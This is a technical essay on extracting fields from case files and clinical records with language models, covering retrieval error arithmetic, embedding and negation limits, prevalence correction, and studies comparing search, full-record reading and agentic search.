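*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for whether passages give a model enough information to answer a question. Passages are sufficient if they support some plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the test with 93% accuracy to 115 human-labelled examples. The definition deliberately allows passages to be wrong, so an answer based on sufficient passages can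 still be wrong.

### The chance that a field is right

Suppose that one passage in a file settles a field. Let r be the chance that the search returns the passage, a the chance that the model reads it correctly, and f the chance that the answer is right without it. The passage either arrives or it doesn't, so

$$P(\text{right}) = r\cdot a + (1-r)\cdot f$$

Missing context and misreading both lower a. With r = 0.90, a = 0.95 and f = 0, the result is 0.855, so the system is wrong about one time in seven even though both components look good individually.

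f is not always 0. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) estimated these quantities for 27 combinations of search method, model and question set, all on Wikipedia text. They also estimated how often each model declined to answer. On the question set that asks whether a claim is supported or refuted, models that answered without the full evidence were still right 81% to 94% of the time.

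Their figures for Gemma 3 12B with embedding search illustrate the formula. The search found the evidence for 60.3% of claims. With the evidence, the model answered 97.9% of the time and 96.2% of those answers were right, so a = 0.942. Without it, the model answered 57.8% of the time and 94.1% of those answers were right, so f = 0.544. The total is 0.603 × 0.942 + 0.397 × 0.544 = 0.784, which matches the success rate they counted directly.

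The training data for those models probably included many of the facts, and questions with only two options are easy to guess. Training gives a model no such facts about a private family, so in a case file f depends mostly on the model's default answer when it finds nothing. If that default is "no", f is 1 when the missed passage is a denial and 0 when it reports the finding. It is therefore fair to assume f = 0 for the findings an agency most wants to catch.

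Reading the full record skips retrieval, so r drops out of the formula. With these numbers, it is more accurate than retrieval if the model reads the whole file correctly more than 85.5% of the time. Passing more chunks to the model raises r, but the extra text can lower a. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, increasing top-k brought more of the right evidence into the prompt, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of chunks and then declined.

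Errors add up across a row. If a table has twenty fields, each is right 85.5% of the time, and errors are independent, then all twenty are right in only about 4% of files, and the average file has 2.9 wrong fields. Real errors are not independent, since one badly scanned report can spoil many fields at once. If all the errors fell in the same files, 85.5% of files would be perfect and the rest entirely wrong. A study that reports only accuracy per field doesn't show where its system lies between these extremes, or how many rows are correct in every field.

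Errors also add up within a field. If an answer needs three separate passages and the search returns each one 90% of the time, it returns all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). If any one of the three is enough, the search returns at least one 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³). A chronic illness that many notes mention in different words is therefore much easier to extract than a history that has to be pieced together from several notes. Verbatim copies help less, because a query that misses one copy will usually miss them all.

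### Fields that a top-k search cannot settle

The formula assumes that a known number of passages is enough to determine a field's value. Several common fields have no such number, and counts are the clearest case. If a patient went to the emergency department twelve times in a year and each visit has its own note, a top-5 search returns at most five of the notes. Setting k to 12 works only if the search ranks all twelve notes above everything else, and nobody knows the number of visits in advance. A k large enough to be safe for every patient would retrieve nearly the whole file.

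Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe this as the difference between "find all" and "find one". They wrote 362 counting questions about a collection of research papers, padded the collection with unrelated documents, and tested methods that ran on models including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Their own method has no fixed cutoff. It filters the collection in rounds and keeps the discarded chunks so it can return to them if a filter was too strict. It recovered up to five times as much of the relevant evidence as standard RAG and agentic systems.

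Fields for the first or latest event are also prone to error, because similarity to a query does not depend on date. The chunk that best matches "housing" may be a long assessment from 2021, while the current answer is one line from last week. Sorting the results by date finds only the latest chunk that the search returned, but calling an entry the latest means that no later one exists in the record. To extract a change over time, such as a move from stable housing to a shelter, the system must find both states, put them in the right order, and miss no state in between.

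Absence is the hardest to establish, because a top-k search returns k chunks whether or not any are relevant, and a file rarely contains a sentence saying that it has no record of something. The evidence for "no record of a suicide attempt" is that a good search failed to find one. The strength of that evidence depends on r and on how common the finding is. Suppose the search returns the passage 90% of the time when it exists. If half of all files contain such a passage, the chance that a file contains one after a search finds none is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%. If only 2% of files contain one, the chance is 0.2%. A search that finds no such passage is therefore fairly reliable evidence of absence for rare findings and much weaker evidence for common ones, such as poverty in child protection files.

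### Three meanings of a blank

When a cell does not contain "yes", the file can be in one of three states:

- **"No"**: someone wrote that the thing is not so, for example that the patient denies smoking.
- **"Not documented"**: nobody wrote anything about it.
- **"Not retrieved"**: someone wrote about it, but the search did not return the passage.

"No" and "not documented" describe the file, while "not retrieved" describes the search.

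The absence of a finding can be hard to detect because the record may not contain the word "no". *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* gives the example of a daughter who says that her father has a good appetite and has been maintaining his weight. Annotators could infer that he had not lost weight. Staff also write denials as acronyms, such as NAD for "nothing abnormal discovered". Once a program has the right sentence, it can classify the finding's status quite well. The classifier in *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* sorted smoking into present, absent, former and unknown, with average F-scores between 0.92 and 0.98 on medical reports.

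If a model works from five retrieved chunks and none of them mentions smoking, its prompt is the same whether nobody asked the patient or the search missed the answer. An instruction to prefer "not documented" when uncertain then turns a failed search into a statement about the file. Rewording the prompt cannot prevent this, because the difference lies in text that the model does not have. Models also sometimes fail to follow the instruction and invent a value. A pipeline can at least store "not found by search" as a separate value, with a list of the documents it searched, so that someone can later read further.

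The results depend on how a researcher handles blanks. Recoding them as "no", as the CDC's rule for homelessness does with most files that don't mention it, turns every retrieval miss into a false negative. Dropping them leaves only the files in which the search worked, and these probably belong to people whose circumstances staff recorded more often or more plainly.

### What embeddings can and cannot rank

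Since r depends on the search, it matters whether embedding search has a ceiling that better training cannot lift. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that it has one. Take n chunks, each with an embedding of d numbers and length 1. Require that for every possible set of k chunks there is some query that ranks exactly that set on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the chunks inside the set and those outside it. Two queries that return different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points can keep that distance from one another on a sphere in d dimensions, and this gives

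$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The expression on the left is the number of different sets of k chunks. With γ = 0.1, a top-10 search over 1,000 chunks needs at least 23 dimensions. A top-1,000 search over a million documents needs at least 3,296, which is close to the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in research use. For a top-5 search over 300 chunks, the size of the invented family file, the formula gives 10, while ordinary embeddings have several hundred dimensions or more. The bound is only a minimum, and the number needed in practice can be higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embedding values directly, with no text involved, a top-2 search over 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound was 4. Even so, the theorem is a problem for searching an agency's entire archive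 for large sets of documents, but hardly for searching a single file.

Real embedding models fail long before they reach this ceiling. Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT test from 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like, with questions such as "who likes apples?" that each have two right answers. The best models of 2025 found fewer than 20% of the right profiles in their top 100. They could not solve a version with only 46 profiles even with 20 results allowed, though 12 dimensions are enough to represent that version perfectly. BM25 came close to a perfect score, but replacing the words in the small version's profiles with synonyms cut its score by more than 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions in one prompt, made no mistakes.

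Later work mostly attributes retrieval failures to how queries are embedded rather than to the number of dimensions. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues proved that embeddings can achieve nearly the widest possible gap between relevant and irrelevant items in a number of dimensions that grows only with k and the logarithm of the collection's size. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues kept the document embeddings fixed and computed the best query embedding they could find for each question. These query embeddings reached at least 95% recall on nearly all of the 20 datasets, while trained models that embed the questions rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed under 25%.

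Some tasks favour several embeddings per text. After training on LIMIT questions, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered the training questions perfectly but had a recall of only 6.8% on new ones, while a late-interaction model, which keeps one embedding per token, had 99.8%. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for certain tasks a single embedding has to be exponentially large, while a modest number of embeddings per text is enough. In a case file, a retrieval miss is more likely to come from a query embedding in the wrong place than from this limit. Running a keyword search alongside the embedding search takes little extra compute and helps protect against such misses, as long as the query includes the words the caseworkers used.

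Retrieval can also fail on negation. "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" share nearly all their words, and *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that their embeddings may be highly similar. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair comes with two questions, one for each document, and a model passes only if it ranks the right document higher both times. Random ranking would pass 25% of pairs. Most models with one embedding per text did worse, because a model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both questions and fails the pair. OpenAI's larger embedding model passed 22.6% and the best single-embedding model 39%. Models that process the question and the documents together did better, up to 77% for o3-mini,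 which is now several generations old.

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, found a far larger gap when searching for scientific abstracts that contradict a claim. Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first correct result is always at the top and 0.5 if it is always second. An elaborate embedding search scored 0.023. A keyword search followed by a filter for 23 common negation phrases and a classifier scored 0.750.

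This weakness matters less for many fields than you would expect from the numbers. If a search for smoking returns "denies smoking", the language model can read the passage and answer "no". The weakness causes harm when a field depends on one passage that contradicts the others, such as a single note of a relapse among many copies of "denies alcohol use".

### From wrong fields to wrong statistics

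Most researchers want the table for counting, and counts can be wrong even when field accuracy is high. Suppose 200 of 10,000 files (2%) contain a finding. The system's sensitivity (recall) is 0.85, about what r = 0.90, a = 0.95 and f = 0 produce. Its specificity, the share of files without the finding that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 0.97. It flags 464 files: 170 of the 200 true cases and 294 of the other 9,800. The system is right on 96.8% of files, but only 37% of the flagged files contain the finding, and the apparent prevalence is 4.6%, more than twice the true figure.

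The same system behaves quite differently on other findings:

| True prevalence | Apparent prevalence | Share of flagged files that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 2% | 4.6% | 37% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 85% |
| 50% | 44% | 97% |

*Misclassification bias in chronic disease case ascertainment algorithms* gives the general rule that a count is too high when sensitivity exceeds precision and too low when sensitivity is lower. At 16.7%, the false alarms and misses cancel out. Something similar happened in *Comparison and bias analysis of medically attended acute gastroenteritis incidence estimates*, where diagnosis codes in health records had a sensitivity of only 36% against patients' survey answers, but false positives largely made up for the missed cases. A count can therefore be about right even when many of the people in it were counted by mistake.

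Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to correct for this in medical screening, and researchers now apply the same correction to labels from language models. If θ is the true prevalence, the system flags a share p of the files:

$$p=\mathrm{Se}\cdot\theta+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Here Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for θ gives

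$$\theta=\frac{p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}=\frac{0.0464+0.97-1}{0.85+0.97-1}=\frac{0.0164}{0.82}=0.02$$

This recovers the true 2% exactly, but only because the example uses the exact sensitivity and specificity. In practice, people estimate both from a hand-checked sample. If the estimated specificity is 0.98 instead of 0.97, the corrected prevalence is 3.2%. If it is 0.95, the result is negative. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two review comments were similar. It found a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, but the specificity was based on 94 pairs with 3 errors. The paper set the corrected prevalence to zero whenever the apparent prevalence was below 3.2%.

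Under the usual binomial formula, estimating the 2% to within half a percentage point would require people to read about 6,400 files without the finding, which is most of the 10,000 that the system was supposed to save them from reading. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because its denominator is then close to zero.

Reading only the flagged files takes much less work, and someone who reads all 464 knows which 170 are right. The 30 missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among 9,536 unflagged files, and a random sample of 500 unflagged files would contain only one or two. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes the same point about job postings labelled by a model. In its data, a random sample of 250 would contain about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate would depend on those few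 records.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that when a finding appears in only about one report in a thousand, a corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study therefore corrects only within the reports that an earlier filter selected, where true cases are common. This keeps the corrected count stable but cannot recover cases that the filter dropped.

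A larger sample does not help if the system's errors differ between groups. Suppose two areas each have 5,000 files and a true prevalence of 2%. Area B's files are longer and give the system more chances to raise a false alarm, so its specificity is lower there. A researcher who checks a pooled sample gets the average specificity, 0.97, and applies it to both areas.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
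| True prevalence | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Apparent prevalence | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| After the pooled correction | 0.8% | 3.2% |

The corrected total for both areas is still 2%, but the correction has widened the false difference between them from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 4. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same problem for errors that vary with the items. Estimating the error rates separately for each group fixes this, but it multiplies the amount of reading by hand.

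Correcting the prevalence also leaves the individual rows unchanged, so any analysis that uses them inherits their errors. Suppose that 30% of people with the finding later lose their housing, against 10% of everyone else. Then 17% of the 464 flagged people lose their housing, against 10% of the rest, so a threefold risk looks like a 1.7-fold one. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) offers a way to correct one common type of survival analysis using only summary figures such as sensitivity and specificity. The method is for researchers who buy extracted data from commercial vendors and never receive the hand-checked records behind those figures. If the vendor gives one sensitivity for all patients, the buyer can't tell whether it holds for the group under study.

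## Experiments that compare searching a record with reading all of it

Searching a record loses accuracy when it misses the passage that determines a field's value, and reading the whole record loses accuracy if the model handles long inputs worse than short ones. To compare these losses, researchers asked the same model the same questions twice, once with passages from a search and once with the whole record. The records ranged from single notes of a few thousand tokens to cancer files that doctors compiled over many years. Search was more accurate in some comparisons and equally or less accurate in others, and much of the difference seems to come from how good the search was.

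### Single notes

Lopez and colleagues used notes on patients treated for opioid addiction at Stanford Hospital. For each note, they filled in 13 fields, including depression, tobacco dependence, homelessness and unemployment. Their search method, CLEAR (clinical entity augmented retrieval), looks for medical terms.

It starts by listing the terms that the hospital's staff use. Flan-T5, an open language model, reads the notes in pieces of under 100 tokens and picks out every entity, meaning any named medical thing such as a disease, drug or symptom. It does this four times with differently worded prompts, and the program merges the lists. The program then selects the entities that are relevant to the field. If the field is depression, it compares each entity's embedding with that of "depression", keeps the entities with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, and has GPT-4 remove any that are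 irrelevant.

The third step adds synonyms from GPT-4 and from a large medical vocabulary called the Unified Medical Language System, in case Flan-T5 missed something. Finally, the program searches each note for every term on the list and extracts the 150 words on either side of each match. The model that fills in the field reads only these windows and answers present, absent or uncertain.

The first step matters much more for some fields than for others. When Lopez and colleagues removed it and relied on synonyms alone, GPT-4's average F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.86. The score for substance use disorder fell by 0.40, while the scores for homelessness and unemployment fell by at most 0.02. Presumably staff write about drug use in more ways than GPT-4 or a dictionary can list.

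The researchers compared CLEAR with an ordinary embedding search that returned the five best chunks, and with the whole note.

| Input | F1, average of six models | F1, GPT-4 | Tokens per note | Model calls per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1,100 | 1.7 |
| Embedding search, top 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 3,800 | 4.9 |
| Whole note | 0.79 | 0.90 | 6,100 | 4.2 |

Scores on whole notes differed widely between models. GPT-4 did slightly better with the whole note than with embedding search, and Flan-T5 scored 0.88 with either. Without those two, the whole-note average is about 0.74. The other four were open models from 2023 and 2024 (Flan-UL2, Med42, Llama 3 and Mixtral), and whole notes ranked last mostly because of their scores.

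Shorter inputs don't seem to fully explain CLEAR's lead over embedding search. To test this, Lopez and colleagues widened CLEAR's windows and shrank the embedding chunks until CLEAR sent more text. With Mixtral, CLEAR's F1 then rose by 0.01 and embedding search's fell by 0.02. Returning ten chunks instead of five helped embedding search, but it overtook CLEAR on only one model, by 0.01.

The choice of test notes favoured searching by terms. The researchers selected notes that contained certain words or belonged to patients with certain diagnosis codes, which would make notes that describe a finding in unusual words rarer than they are in practice. They also dropped the 12 notes on which two annotators disagreed. The notes were short, with a median of 1,778 tokens in the Stanford collection, so a top-5 search of 490-token chunks could return nearly all of a typical note.

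### A month of notes

*Less Context, Same Performance* (Cheetirala, Raut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell from 30 days of notes which patients had a complication after surgery. The 2,294 patients came from Mount Sinai, a group of New York hospitals, and the surgery department's registry listed a complication for 996 of them. The models received either all the notes or only the best-matching chunks. Using the chunks cut the input from about 75,000 tokens per patient to about 5,800.

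| Model | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Search | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | All notes | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Search | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All notes | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Search | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | All notes | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| None: flag every patient | – | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

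The last row is the F1 score a program would get by answering "yes" for every patient, given that 996 of the 2,294 patients had a complication. None of the six set-ups beat it, so their equal F1 scores are weak evidence that searching a record works as well as reading all of it.

The paper's main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a random patient with a complication above a random patient without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the six set-ups scored between 0.57 and 0.67. The differences between searching the notes and reading them in full were not statistically significant, but with scores this close to guessing, searching had little room to lower accuracy.

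With all the notes, GPT-4o flagged about 1,950 patients, of whom about 1,050 had no recorded complication, and it missed about 100 real cases. With search, it flagged about 1,330, roughly 630 of them wrongly, and missed about 290. An agency with enough staff to check the false alarms would prefer the full notes, and one that is short of reviewers might prefer search.

The results for the two open models need more caution. Llama took 0.58 seconds per patient on the full notes and 0.45 seconds on the retrieved chunks, although the full notes were about thirteen times as long. The software may therefore have cut the long inputs short without anyone noticing. The saving in money is clearer, because processing all patients with GPT-4o cost $430 with the full notes and $33 with the retrieved chunks.

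### Several hospital stays

AlMannaa and colleagues used four sets of questions about patients in MIMIC, a public database of anonymised records from one US hospital. Clinicians had written or checked the answers. Two of the sets ask for a phrase from one short record. The other two, EHR-DS-QA and EHRNoteQA, ask for a written answer and have records of up to 131,000 tokens. Each answer in EHR-DS-QA is in a single note, while EHRNoteQA requires the model to combine several discharge summaries.

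To measure how much irrelevant notes hurt, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, on EHRNoteQA. It got a correctness rating of 76 out of 100 when it read only the notes that a question was about, and 68 when it read the patient's whole history. A perfect search could therefore raise the rating by about eight points over reading the whole history.

Their actual search combined keywords, embeddings and reranking. They tried six versions, passing the model either the chunks or the full notes that the chunks came from. For records of more than 8,000 tokens, the table gives the average of three scores: a model's rating of correctness, a test of whether the answer logically agrees with the reference, and the similarity of their wording.

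| Question set | Model | Best search | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR-DS-QA, answer in one note | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 70.2 | 61.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 67.5 | 61.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 67.0 | 62.8 |
| EHRNoteQA, answer in several notes | HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 69.0 | 69.4 |

This comparison favors search a little, because the researchers chose the best of six search versions for each row using the same questions they reported results on, but tested only one version of reading the full record. The two smaller models gained between 6 and 9 points from search, which is probably too much for that choice alone to explain. The largest model gained 4 points when one note held the answer and nothing when several did.

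On a multiple-choice version of EHRNoteQA, Qwen2.5 32B did much better when it was given the text surrounding each match. It answered 78% to 81% of questions correctly from chunks alone, 92% from the full notes that seven matching chunks came from, and 90% from the full record. It scored 58% with no record at all, so many of the correct answers can be guessed from the options.

AlMannaa and colleagues also looked at which kinds of question suit which input. They used Gemini 3 Flash to sort the 185 EHRNoteQA questions on longer records into four types, and it was 85% accurate on a sample that people checked.

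| Question type | Questions | Search better | Full record better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's status, discharge instructions, course of the stay | 47 | 62% | 28% |
| Specific facts, such as drugs and laboratory values | 93 | 45% | 45% |
| Change over time, order of events | 41 | 37% | 54% |
| Absence of something | 4 | 75% | 25% |

Search did better on 29 status questions and full reading on 13, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. On questions about change over time, full reading led by 22 to 15, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. An advantage for full reading is plausible here because search returns separate moments from a longer history, but it needs a larger test. The paper also concludes that search is better at recognising when information is absent. That conclusion rests on the four questions in the table and three more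 from a smaller set that the researchers sorted by hand, and search won two of those three. The researchers' notes on individual answers slightly favour full reading.

### Records built up over years

Moll and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (2025), in which Myers and colleagues gave models three tasks on hospital patients' records. Models did as well when they searched the records as when they were given a long input of up to 128,000 tokens. Myers and colleagues warned that nobody could tell whether this result would hold on harder questions, because no collection of long records had answers that experts had agreed on.

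Moll and colleagues built a collection of 44,962 German documents from 811 patients whom a university hospital in Munich treated for multiple myeloma between 2001 and 2026. They sampled 100 patients and asked five questions about each patient's record, drawn from a bank of 48. The easiest questions can be answered from one entry, such as whether the patient is receiving a certain drug on a certain date. Harder questions need entries from several dates, such as all the periods in which a patient took a drug. The hardest require applying medical criteria to the whole file, such as whether the patient qualifies for a new cell therapy.

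Two oncologists answered each question separately, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The oncologists' agreement (kappa) fell from 0.69 on the easiest questions to 0.57 on the hardest. The researchers dropped 31 questions, nearly all because both oncologists declined to answer them, leaving 469. They ran every method ten times on the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the experts', with partial credit for incomplete lists.

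| Method | All questions | One entry | Several dates | Criteria | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single embedding search | 71.5 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 48.9 | 2.3 |
| Single search with rewritten queries, keywords and reranking | 76.1 | 84.7 | 77.7 | 53.9 | – |
| Iterative search | 75.4 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 6.6 |
| Full record | 75.8 | 85.0 | 75.7 | 55.7 | 5.0 |
| Agentic search | 79.6 | 86.2 | 79.5 | 65.1 | 20.9 |

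Plain embedding search did clearly worse than giving the model the full record. Adding keywords, rewritten queries and reranking closed the gap, and repeating the search in several rounds brought no further improvement. A good search matched the full record on these harder questions too, as it had in Myers and colleagues' study. With no record the model scored 1.3%, so these questions, unlike the multiple-choice ones on MIMIC, could almost never be answered without it.

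Agentic search scored 3.8 points higher than reading the full record, a statistically significant difference. On the hardest questions, which made up a fifth of the total, it led by 9.4 points, and this accounted for nearly half of the overall lead. The differences on the two easier levels were small enough to be due to chance.

Agentic search also had a larger lead on long records. For the ten patients with the longest files, each over about 245,000 tokens, agentic search matched the experts on 75.3% of questions, compared with 63.9% for iterative search and 61.8% for reading the full record. The sample is small, and Moll and colleagues call this result exploratory. In the other 90 patients, they found no significant difference between agentic search and either of the other two methods.

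The full-record method also left out the oldest documents for those ten patients. It added documents from newest to oldest until they filled the model's context window, which is about 131,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b. Based on the study's ratio of characters to tokens, the same probably happened to most of the next 23 patients. This may explain why the method did badly on questions about when something first happened, such as the first scan to show new bone damage. It got 40% of those right, against 52% for iterative search, though there were only 20 such questions.

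A second test used 89 questions about 20 myeloma patients in MIMIC. Agentic search again scored highest, at 84.9%, followed by the single embedding search at 79.2%, iterative search at 77.9% and the full record at 74.1%. The last three scores are too close to rank those methods on so few questions.

### Where the agent's extra points came from

The agent in the Munich study had its library of instruction modules as well as search tools. Moll and colleagues switched off one component at a time. Removing the date and type filters, the scoring calculators, the running list of evidence or the advance plan lowered the score by at most 0.4 points. Removing the library lowered it to 76.6%, and lowered the score on the hardest questions from 65.1% to 53.3%.

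An agent without the library was therefore about as good as a model that read the full record. The other methods never received the library, so the experiment can't show whether a model with the full record and the library's instructions would have matched the agent. The haematologists who helped write the questions worked at the same hospital as the agent's developers, and Moll and colleagues accept that the agent's design may have unintentionally suited the questions.

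The lead also depended on the model. The researchers repeated the comparison with four others, all of which ran on the hospital's own hardware.

| Model | Single embedding search | Iterative search | Full record | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.9 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 77.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64.9 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.5 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 75.0 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
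| Gemma 4 31B | 74.7 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 |

The agent scored 4 to 9 points higher than reading the full record with the three models that did worst on full records, and less than a point higher with the other two. Gemma 4 with iterative search had the best result in the study, at 82.4%. Gemma 4 is a fairly small model, which suggests that changing the model can improve results as much as changing the method. With gpt-oss-120b, iterative search took about a third as long as the agent.

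### What the remaining errors looked like

The senior haematologist read all 115 answers that differed from the experts' in the weakest of the agent's ten runs. The agent was right and the experts wrong in 11 cases, and both answers were defensible in 39, so the percentages above understate how often the agent was correct. Another 6 answers were partly correct, and 2 were technical failures. The remaining 57 were clear errors, or 12.2% of the 469 questions. The two oncologists had clearly disagreed with each other at a similar rate, on 64 questions (13.6%).

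The haematologist counted an error as clinically significant if a doctor who relied on it would probably make a different treatment decision. By that test, 33 of the agent's 57 errors (58%) were significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' 64 disagreements (19%). The agent made significant errors at a rate of about 7% at every level of difficulty, including simple lookups, which a reviewer might be least inclined to check.

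The researchers say the comparison may favour the agent, because they measured the oncologists against each other but the agent against the final, corrected answer. The haematologist who judged the errors had also drafted the questions and settled the oncologists' disagreements, and he knew which system he was judging. A second oncologist regraded 46 answers without seeing the first grades, and the two reached a kappa of 0.80 on severity, so the grading at least seems repeatable.

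Two reviewers also checked whether the agent's citations supported its answers, using 48 answers that matched the experts' and 48 that did not. The citations fully supported all 48 matching answers and 26 of the others. Some of those 26 were probably defensible, but a reviewer who checked only whether the quoted passage supported the answer would have accepted more than half of the 48 that did not match.

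In 18 answers, the citations gave no support at all. The agent had failed to retrieve the document in 15 of these, and in the other 3 it had retrieved the document but not used it. Repeated searching therefore does not eliminate retrieval misses, which Moll and colleagues found to be the main cause of error on simple lookups. On the hardest questions, the agent more often had the right evidence but combined it incorrectly.

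The study provides less evidence about gaps in the record. It left out questions that neither oncologist would answer, and when the record had no sign of a treatment, it accepted "never given" and "not documented" as the same answer.

### Agents against a chart in one prompt

With real records, researchers can only compare a model's answer with what the staff wrote down. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing the patients. The researchers grouped medical exam questions that could plausibly describe one person and had a language model write them up as a chart with two to eight visits. Their program fixed the diagnoses before the model wrote any text, so the right answers do not depend on the chart. Ten doctors each judged five real and five invented charts and were correct 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

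Park and colleagues then tested three models on 100 of these patients under three conditions. In the first, the model received the relevant chart in one prompt and answered at once. In the second, an agent received the same text but worked through it in steps, with up to 40 actions. In the third, the agent received only a patient number and had to find the information itself with 13 tools. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of working in steps, and comparing the last two shows the effect of having to search. All scores run from 0 to 1.

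| Task | Model | Chart in one prompt | Agent given the chart | Agent that searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all the patient's diagnoses | GPT 5.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Summarise the chart | GPT 5.3 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Find the sections relevant to a diagnosis | GPT 5.3 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
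| | Mistral Large | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Work out why a doctor ordered a scan | GPT 5.3 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

On the last three tasks, the model did best or nearly best when it answered immediately. The step-by-step procedure lowered the score in all nine cases, and also requiring the model to search usually made little further difference. Part of the loss came from sessions that scored zero because they never produced a usable answer. These sessions took in 145,000 tokens on average, compared with 60,000 for successful sessions.

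When listing diagnoses, by contrast, all three models scored higher with the agent that searched, by 0.14 to 0.34. This task is the closest of the four to filling in fields from a long file, because the evidence lies in several visits. The size of the gain is somewhat suspect, though. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest score with the chart in one prompt and the highest of all with search. The program also copies each patient's earlier diagnoses into the problem list of every later visit, so an agent that opens the last visit finds most of the answer already written. Real problem lists are often out of date or wrong, but Park and colleagues did not add contradictions, gaps or documentation errors to their charts.

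### Why the studies disagree

Differences in search quality explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. With GPT-4 on single notes, reading the whole note scored 0.02 higher than an embedding search but 0.07 lower than a search by medical terms. In the Munich study, reading the full record scored 4 points higher than one search and the same as a better one. A researcher who tests only a plain embedding search will tend to conclude that reading everything is better, but the same model with a better search may show no difference or the reverse.

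Whether search helps also depends on the model. In AlMannaa and colleagues' test, search helped the smaller models but not the largest, and the agent in Munich most helped models that handled full records poorly. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (October 2026) is consistent with this. It tested four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on invented conversations with patients, and compared the full history with recent history and several kinds of selected history, within a limit of 7,000 tokens. Selecting past episodes generally gave the most accurate answers, including when the evidence lay far back. But methods that answered well when the evidence existed did not reliably decline to answer when it was missing.

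The effect of record length on this comparison probably depends on the model. Search and full reading performed similarly for most of the Munich patients, and the large gaps appeared among files that were too long for the model's context window. Those gaps are due as much to discarding documents to make the files fit as to the difficulty of reading a long text. The same files would fit into the million-token windows of several newer models.

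Retrieved text is both shorter and more relevant than the full record, so it is hard to tell which difference explains any benefit from search. *EHR-RAG* (2026), which predicts outcomes such as readmission from coded hospital data, uses a control that would help separate the two. It also gives the model randomly chosen parts of the record, similar in length to the search results. If the random parts do as well as the search results, the benefit comes from shortness alone.

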